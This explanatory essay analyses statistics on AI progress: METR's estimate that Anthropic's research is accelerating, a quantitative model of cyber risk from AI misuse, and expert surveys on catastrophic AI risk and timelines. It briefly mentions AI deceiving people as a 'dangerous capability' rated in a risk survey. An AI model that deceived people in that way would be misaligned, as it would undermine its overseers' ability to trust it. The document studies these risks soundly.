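To calculate a change in slope, an analyst has to decide where the old trend ends. Suppose a company's scores rise by one point a month, from 100 to 118 over 18 months. One unusually good model then adds 6 points at once, after which scores rise at the same rate as before and reach 130 in month 24.

If the analyst puts the break at month 12 and measures growth from there to the end, scores rise 18 points in 12 months, or 1.5 times the old rate. With the break at month 18, just before the jump, they rise 12 points in six months, twice the old rate. If the break comes just after the jump, growth does not accelerate. An interval that treats the date as fixed leaves out this uncertainty, and will be too narrow if the analyst picked the date because the scores seemed to turn upwards there.

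Anthropic's data raised this question in the spring of 2026. A line through the company's most capable models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or five months of growth at the old rate, but the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have used more computing power for Mythos Preview than the trend would predict. If so, later models might return to a slower pace.

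METR had access to Anthropic's figures on training compute (the computing power used to train the models) and says it is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. This is strong evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, although outsiders cannot verify METR's claim.

METR's overall judgment also depends on when its baseline starts. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. In Epoch AI's analysis of all developers, the best score on the index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, so METR was comparing Anthropic's recent pace with a period when the industry as a whole was already improving faster than in 2022 and 2023. If progress sped up gradually, there is no true break date, and an average for the year since October 2025 would understate the pace at the end of that year.

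### Adding the unreleased models

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for several unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report published with the model, had given an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

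The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The extra models matter more for the shape of the trend than for the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors), the blogger thezvi points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. He argues that this explanation no longer works once the unreleased models are added, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump.

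Analysts also need a consistent rule for dating models. If a company gains 24 points in the 12 months before it finishes training its latest model, the rate is 2 points a month. If the analyst instead uses that model's release date, two months later, the rate is 1.7. A constant delay between training and release would not affect the slope, but using release dates for old models and training dates for new ones would make progress appear to accelerate.

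Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, concluded that only the internal models show that progress is speeding up. If he is right, anyone tracking AI through public releases or public indices, including Epoch's, will notice an acceleration months after it begins.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The 1.9 ratio measures a difference between two periods but cannot establish its cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports the 80% figure and METR's caution that it is uncertain. The figure has no interval and depends on a judgment about what would have happened if Anthropic had used less AI.

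The figure refers only to the increase in pace, though readers could easily mistake it for the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would then have improved its models at about 1.18 times the old pace.

That calculation assumes that the causes add up. If they multiply, and 80% refers to the logarithm of the acceleration, AI contributed a factor of 1.67 and everything else a factor of 1.14. The two methods give similar results, and uncertainty in the inputs changes the result much more. If the total acceleration was 1.3 and AI caused half of the increase, AI added 0.15 times the old pace. If the total was 3 and AI caused 90% of the increase, it added 1.8 times the old pace, which is 12 times as much.

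METR's case that AI caused a large share of the speedup depends partly on ruling out compute as the cause and partly on what Anthropic's staff reported. Other explanations remain, such as better research ideas or more researchers, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The staff described AI mainly as an assistant. According to CNA, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

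The most dramatic but weakest evidence comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic employees. Those with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because employees put little effort into them and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace.

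A simple formula shows how large the difference between the two can be. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

If tasks that take up half the time ($s = 0.5$) become twelve times faster ($k = 12$), the overall speed-up is only a factor of 1.85. Waiting for experiments to finish or for colleagues to make decisions can easily take up the other half. A company can therefore honestly report a twelvefold speed-up in some tasks while moving less than twice as fast overall.

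METR (2026), a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, had already criticised the sample size and wording of one of the company's staff surveys. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and noted that earlier METR research had found it difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked what survey question had produced an earlier fourfold productivity figure and how long people had spent answering it. It suggested that Anthropic stop publishing such surveys if the company did not find them informative.

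Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to convert the increase into "researcher uplift", the factor by which a researcher's total effective output increases. All his models gave an uplift above 2, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. That assumption is generous for code written by AI. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

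### Anthropic's own figures and its threshold

Anthropic had published its own assessment in a risk report in August. According to Benzinga (2026), the report found that AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate.

Brinsa writes that the private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

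METR has a good point. Suppose an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, which would be very precise for this subject. If the errors are normally distributed and the analyst has no other information, the probability that the true value exceeds 2 is about 44%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately describes the estimate, but most readers would assume it was further below 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

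The distinction matters because some of Anthropic's commitments depend on how much AI speeds up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further in her reaction to the November assessment. From her reading of it and of Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

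METR's estimate of 1.9 is not enough to determine whether AI has doubled the speed of research, both because its interval includes 2 and because it uses a different baseline from Anthropic's. In its August statement, Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the company's progress in 2024 and 2025, when its staff already used AI. Suppose AI contributed a factor of 1.67 to the acceleration since then, as in the calculation above, and had already made research 1.2 times faster in the earlier period. Multiplying the two factors gives 2.0, so a slightly different guess about the earlier period would put the total above or below 2.

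Anthropic's later estimates moved in the same direction as METR's. thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the Haiku 5.5 card then gave 1.7. These figures are not a series of monthly measurements, because the models included had changed and "at least 1.5" is a lower bound.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index instead measures who leads the company's AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings.

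A model might overstate the contribution of similar models. If it wrongly classified 10% of human-led work as led by Claude, a true share of 18% would appear as about 26%. But the same error rate in February would have produced a figure of at least 10%, far above the published one. A constant error of this kind therefore cannot explain much of the rise, but a growing one could, for example if Claude's newer work looks more independent in the records than it was. Having people rate a sample without seeing the model's classifications would help detect a growing error.

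Even if the share of work that Claude leads were rated perfectly, it would not measure the speed of research. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and save little time if those projects are minor, or if people lead the slowest ones. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. His conclusion assumes that Claude's share will keep rising, even through kinds of work that may be harder to hand over.

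### Judging a range without its evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could not overrule it. METR could only disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing material. It had submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's table of evidence shows that METR saw but could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version only summarizes the data METR received, because Anthropic redacted the detailed description.

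Anthropic argued that the details would help other developers speed up. That is plausible for a recipe that makes training more efficient, but harder for outsiders to judge for a growth rate or a forecast. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and McCandlish acknowledged that commercial sensitivity was one of his reasons.

The redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can examine METR's chart of index scores, which includes the unreleased models, and draw a different line through the points, but they cannot inspect the internal benchmarks behind the scores. METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it is not confident and changed its view several times as it received more detail. Readers cannot check this conclusion even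 partly, because Anthropic removed the analysis they would need to judge whether METR had overlooked something.

METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. For a member of the public, the range from 1.3 to 3 is mainly testimony about what a group of specialists believed after seeing evidence that others may not see. Its value depends on how far the reader trusts the group. Suppose a reader would give an acceleration above 1.5 a probability of 85% if METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and 40% if it did not. The same published range would then lead to an overall probability of about 81% if the reader has 90% trust in METR's interpretation, and about 63% if the reader has 50% trust.

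There are some reasons to trust METR's estimate. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Evidence is more persuasive when it changes the minds of informed people who expected otherwise. METR also published a conclusion that contradicted Anthropic's public account, which it probably would not have done if it were eager to please the company.

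However, METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. In a few other cases, Anthropic withheld information from METR, so even the unredacted report did not cover everything relevant.

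METR found much of the redacted evidence more informative than the public evidence. But it also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. People who accepted the estimate sometimes treated the redacted evidence as further support for it. thezvi, for example, reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but the redacted evidence might instead have narrowed the range or moved it down.

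Brinsa criticized the arrangement more than the estimate, objecting that the public got METR's conclusion without the evidence for it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't imply that the conclusion is wrong or that readers should go back to Anthropic's August statement, which had even less outside scrutiny.

Some later checks do not require Anthropic to reveal its methods. If the company releases Models 2, 3 and 4, Epoch and others can test them on public benchmarks to see whether the steeper slope persists on a scale that Anthropic does not control. A second evaluator with the same access could assess the evidence without seeing METR's estimate. McCandlish said in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched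 his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

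## A model of cyber risk from AI misuse

To estimate how much harm people could do with an AI model, an analyst has to work out who would misuse it, how often, how successfully and at what cost to the victims. Knowing that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before isn't enough. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks in dollars of damage per year. Many of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

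### Four factors multiplied together

Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of victim and a general method. The attackers range from an amateur with at most $1,000 to spend to the top cyber unit of a major state. The victims include small firms, electricity networks and arms makers. In each scenario, the expected annual loss is

$$L = N \times A \times P \times D,$$

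where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from a successful attack.

One scenario concerns ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. For attacks on small and medium-sized companies without useful help from AI, Murray and colleagues estimate 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage. The product is about $102 million a year. The 6.4% is itself a product, because an attack has to succeed at every stage. (The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics".)

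Even this baseline depends on poor data, since criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. For example, Murray and colleagues take a survey's average ransom of $106,000, treat it as a median, and multiply it by the ratio of mean to median in an earlier survey to get a mean of $550,000. They assume 30% of victims pay, which makes the expected ransom $165,000 per successful attack. If the $106,000 was already a mean, the expected ransom is only about $32,000. The estimate of total damage would then fall by just 16%, because recovering from an attack costs much more than the ransom.

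Murray and colleagues could check the baseline against outside figures. If all ransomware criminals earned as much as those in the scenario, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, not far from a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. No such check exists for attacks that use AI models nobody has built yet.

### From benchmark results to judgments

The model has three levels of AI capability. At the baseline, attackers get no significant benefit from AI. "State of the art" means the best benchmark results that Murray and colleagues could find in autumn 2025, so the label no longer describes the best models. "Saturated" means an AI that reliably solves the tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench (puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (which uses real software vulnerabilities).

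Placing an actual AI system on this scale requires a rough approximation. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which stood 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in a list of 47 tasks ordered from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved two of those and three much harder ones. They chose 14 because the five positions add up to 113, while the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including 15 would exceed 113.

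The next step is expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining numerical judgments, because no formula converts a solved benchmark task into a number of criminals. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For each of ten risk factors and five benchmark tasks, an expert assumed that criminals had an AI able to solve that task and all easier ones. The expert then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lay between them. After a group discussion, everyone answered again.

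Nine scenarios would require thousands of such estimates. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. A human expert then looked for implausible answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for this approach because AI panels would be cheap and fast enough to keep up with changing threats, if their judgment proves good enough.

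In the ransomware scenario, which both panels assessed, the AI panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI panel's. Murray and colleagues therefore suspect that the AI panel's totals are too low, though nobody knows whether the human experts were right.

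### From judgments to a distribution of losses

Each judgment becomes a probability distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. For quantities they use a related curve called PERT, which has a minimum $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a maximum $b$. Its mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}.$$

If an expert's best guess is 10 criminal groups and the fitted curve runs from 5 to 45, the mean is 15. The mean is 50% higher than the best guess because the curve extends much further above 10 than below it.

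A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the factors. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values and records the loss. In the ransomware scenario, repeating this 100,000 times with the AI panel's estimates produced a distribution of annual losses.

Drawing all the factors from the same expert preserves part of the correlation between them. An expert who expects AI to attract many new criminals may also expect each of them to attack more often. Taking each factor from a different expert would lose this link and probably make the final range too narrow.

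Within each expert's turn, however, the simulation draws the factors independently, so it leaves out the possibility that one misjudgment about AI makes all of that expert's answers too low. A companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), criticises published risk estimates for neglecting such dependencies. It lists copulas among the possible remedies. These are functions that link separate distributions so that their values tend to rise and fall together.

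### How uncertainty grows when factors multiply

A simplified example shows how much these correlations can matter. Suppose each of the four factors has a 90% range from one third of its median to three times its median. Suppose also that each is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the rule for the variance of a sum applies, with four variances and six pairs of factors. If every pair has the same correlation $\rho$ between its logarithms, the 90% range of the product extends in either direction by a factor of

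$$k = 3^{\sqrt{4 + 12\rho}}.$$

With independent factors, $k$ is 3², or 9. With perfect correlation, it is 3⁴, or 81. If the median loss is $100 million, the results are as follows:

| Correlation between factors | 90% range of the loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11 million to $900 million | $244 million |
| 0.5 | $3.1 million to $3.2 billion | $930 million |
| 1 | $1.2 million to $8.1 billion | $3.5 billion |

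A positive correlation is plausible, because if AI is more useful to criminals than the experts think, there will probably be more attackers, more attempts and more successes. But more attacks could also draw more police attention and lead groups to hold back. Negative correlations like this would narrow the range.

In every row the median is the same, but the mean rises with the width of the range. For a lognormal distribution,

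$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{s^2/2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. A loss cannot fall more than $100 million below a median of $100 million, but it can be billions above. Those rare large values pull the mean up and leave the median where it is. With independent factors, the probability that the loss is below its mean is 75%. With perfect correlation it is 91%, so $3.5 billion would be a poor description of a typical outcome.

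A report should give both the mean and the median because they have different uses. A government that wants to add up expected damage from several kinds of attack needs means, since medians generally cannot be added. Someone who wants a figure that the loss is as likely to exceed as to fall below needs the median.

The choice between the mean and the median can also affect whether a risk counts as acceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks, which record how uncertain quantities depend on one another, to help set limits on cyber risk. Murray and colleagues use the same kind of network. If a regulator set the limit at an annual loss of $1 billion, the mean in the last row of the table would be far above it and the median far below it.

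### What the simulations produced

For ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, the AI panel's estimates gave these annual losses:

| AI capability | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art (autumn 2025) | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

The $103 million in the first row almost equals the $102 million that Murray and colleagues calculated without AI, but this doesn't mean that AI made no difference. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, and the two can differ greatly. For example, multiplying the most likely values of the nine uncertain technical stages gives a success rate of about 11%, but the most likely value in the simulation is 1.6%. For some stages, the estimates extend much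 further below the best guess than above it, including one with a most likely value of 61% and a 5th percentile of 10%.

Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the means with and without AI. On that measure, state-of-the-art AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Saturated AI raised the estimates further. No single factor was the main cause of the increase across scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

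The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a major state. The AI panel reasoned that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the drop came from the shape of the panel's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. In the PERT example, keeping the best guess of 10 groups but changing the range from 5–45 to 7–13 would reduce the mean from 15 to 10, and the estimated risk would fall by a third.

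Murray and colleagues report that the variance of the total loss almost always grows with AI capability. Some of this growth comes from larger losses, because doubling every possible loss quadruples the variance. In the ransomware scenario, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles grows from $1.74 billion to $2.88 billion. The ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th, however, falls from 199 for state-of-the-art AI to 96 for saturated AI.

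The human experts' results are better evidence that uncertainty grows with AI capability. Their distributions had heavier tails at higher levels of capability, even after Murray and colleagues adjusted for overall width. That makes sense, since nobody had observed the effects of such capable AI. The AI panel's estimates showed no clear pattern like this. The mean of the human estimates also lay above the 75th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, that happens only if the 90% range extends from the median by a factor of more than about 9.2 in each direction.

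The charts that compare scenarios show much less of the uncertainty. Their error bars cover only the middle 50% of the simulated losses, and the charts divide those losses by the mean baseline as if that mean were known exactly.

### Which factor causes the uncertainty

Murray and colleagues used a measure called Borgonovo's delta to find which factor contributes most to the uncertainty. It estimates how much the whole distribution of losses would change, on average, if someone learned the exact value of one factor. A delta of zero means learning the value would not change the distribution.

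Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of a loss below $100 million, a 30% chance of one between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 20% chance of a larger one. An analyst then learns whether the number of attackers is high or low, having considered both equally likely. If it is high, the chances become 30%, 35% and 35%. If it is low, they become 70%, 25% and 5%. Either way, 20 percentage points of probability move between bands, so delta is 0.2. The real calculation compares smooth curves instead of three bands. Because it uses the whole curve, delta also captures changes in the spread of losses that a comparison of averages would miss.

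Murray and colleagues found that knowing any one factor would not be enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and they infer that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. This goes a little further than the finding supports, since two factors could together account for most of the uncertainty. Still, better data on one factor would not narrow the result much. In the example with four independent factors, learning one of them exactly would reduce the uncertainty in the product only from a factor of 9 to a factor of about 6.7.

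### What the simulation cannot contain

Increasing the number of draws from 100,000 to 10 million would make the percentiles more stable but would not add anything the model leaves out. The nine scenarios do not add up to total cyber risk, and Murray and colleagues say that covering much more of it would require many more models. Entirely new kinds of attack are especially difficult to model because an attack that nobody carries out today has a baseline of zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero.

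Other omissions could make the estimates too high. The model leaves out improvements in defence, although defenders can use AI too. It also assumes that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities, as if no safeguard worked.

The simulation also cannot detect errors that the experts share. If all nine overestimated how well puzzle-solving carries over to real attacks, the true loss could lie outside the entire distribution. Shared errors are more likely with the AI panel, because its five specialists were the same AI model with different instructions. Their answers varied less than the human experts' did, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect a lack of diversity instead of real agreement. The panel also sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, which contradicts its instructions. A reviewer can spot that kind of mistake, but cannot tell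 from plausible estimates that all five specialists were wrong in the same way.

Another weak point is that neither of the two benchmarks tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although the phishing scenario depends on it. The model's developers said in replies to comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post that presents the model, that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. Some experts had objected that a benchmark task had little to do with the stage of an attack they were asked to judge. The developers plan to add more realistic tests and analyses of what AI models do during the tests.

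Better data on real attackers would help too. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that together they had used AI for all 14 tactics. Anthropic selected accounts it had enough detail on, so they are not a random sample of attackers. The finding also doesn't show how much AI improved the attackers' chances of success.

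Finally, the distribution describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year, so the 95th percentile of $1.75 billion is not the loss to expect in the worst year out of twenty. Murray and colleagues note that rare disasters may account for much of the expected damage, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given amount. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, gives experts' estimates of such a probability if AI capable of creating self-spreading malware became widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These medians are the middle answers among a small group of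 respondents, not medians of a simulated loss.

### The case for modelling with sparse data

Murray and colleagues argue that quantitative modelling is better than the usual alternative, in which AI companies test whether an AI model has a dangerous capability and add safeguards if it does. Since nobody estimates the resulting harm, nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. With a quantitative model, critics can at least see where they disagree. If an expert accepts the success rate but rejects the number of attackers, the analyst can recompute the loss with a different number. According to the replies on LessWrong, asking experts only for the final risk would lose this advantage.

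*Quantitative AI risk assessment* also compares the model to WASH-1400, a 1975 study that was the first to apply probabilistic methods systematically to reactor safety. The American nuclear regulator partly disowned the study in 1979, but because its assumptions were explicit, others could check and improve them.

The comparison supports publishing a model's structure more than trusting its first results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can divide a power system into parts and combine their failure rates, but cannot do the same with a modern AI model. Where data are scarce, the paper recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. For the ransomware scenario with state-of-the-art AI, "roughly $10 million to $2 billion a year" conveys nearly as much as the simulated percentiles.

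## Expert panels on AI risk and AI timelines

Murray and colleagues asked experts about the parts of a risk and calculated the total from their answers. Large surveys usually ask for the final probability directly. This lets them cover risks that nobody knows how to model, but readers can't see how respondents reached their numbers. The headline figure depends on who answered, how the question was worded and how the organisers combined the answers.

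The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in 2025. It compares the forecasts of AI experts with those of the public and of "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry, so most of them do not build AI.

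### Two sizes of disaster

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its results for two very different kinds of harm. The smaller is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability of this at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%.

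The larger is a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel estimated its probability under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
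|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Each of the six figures assumes a scenario, so none is the experts' overall probability of an AI catastrophe. If someone held the median views, thought only these two scenarios were possible, and gave rapid progress a 20% chance, their estimate of the risk by 2100 would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If they gave rapid progress a 50% chance, it would be 6%.

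### What the middle half of the answers means

Charts of survey results often show the median with a band for the middle half of the answers, and on some questions this band is very wide. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

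The band from 30 to 81% measures disagreement among the experts, like the range of the officers' estimates in Obama's meeting. If the institute asked four times as many similar experts, a confidence interval for the median would become about half as wide, but the band would hardly change.

Other bands describe each respondent's own uncertainty. When LEAP asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, each respondent gave several dates with different probabilities. The median answers were a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming AGI arrives this century. This band would be just as wide if every expert gave these same dates, but narrow if each felt sure of a different year.

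Close agreement can also be misleading. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 AI models from 33 developers a survey question about human extinction. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. According to the paper, the models were probably repeating their training data, which includes published expert polls. If so, their answers add little to those polls.

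### What an average hides

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

MIT FutureTech, a research group, displays the survey question and results online. Experts were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk in 2025–2030, assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The display shows the average number of points for each level.

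An average can hide a deep disagreement. If ten experts all put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the average is 10%. If five say 0% and five say 20%, the average is also 10%, and so is the median, although nobody on the panel believes that figure. In the divided panel, half the experts see no danger and the other half see twice as much as the average suggests. A government would want to know this, because finding out which half is right could change its policy completely. The average is 10% again if nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, but then the median is 1%. (There are other rules for pooling probabilities, which can give different results again.)

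Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. For "dangerous capabilities", such as an AI's ability to deceive people or design weapons, the experts put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval reflects only the chance variation in which experts took part, not the uncertainty about the risk itself.

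The interval does allow a rough estimate of how much the experts disagreed. Its width implies a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Because experts rated only the risks they knew about, each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of raters gives a standard deviation of 14 to 31 points for individual answers. Many experts must therefore have given answers far from 21.5%.

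Press reports often leave out even the interval. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* calls dangerous capabilities the biggest threat, at 21.5%, ahead of cyberattacks and weapons, at 21%. The interval for cyberattacks and weapons runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, so the survey doesn't show which of the two threats is bigger.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a harm such as global democratic collapse. The larger of LEAP's two disasters would kill about 800 million people, and a $100 billion loss counts only as the smaller. The two surveys can therefore give very different probabilities of "catastrophe" without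 contradicting each other.

The finding is also not enough to calculate the chance that at least one of the 18 catastrophes will happen. If each had a probability of exactly 10%, that chance would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they could only happen together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this, but they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated.

The MIT panel seems more worried than LEAP's, even about harms of similar size. LEAP's median expert put the chance of the smaller disaster at 62% and, if it happens, the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031 from any AI-related cause. The MIT panel's average was 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The MIT figure may be higher partly because it is an average, which a few very high answers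 can raise, and because it counts harms to rights and democracy. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts, especially about the risks they specialise in.

### An 80% chance and the year 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a LEAP wave from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

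It is easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. For one person who held both views, the probability by 2050 would be

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40.$$

For someone who gives the condition an 80% chance of holding, the overall probability would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. The median expert's conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. If it rises steadily between those years, it passes 62.5% around 2057, so the unconditional median is about seven years later than the headline date of 2050.

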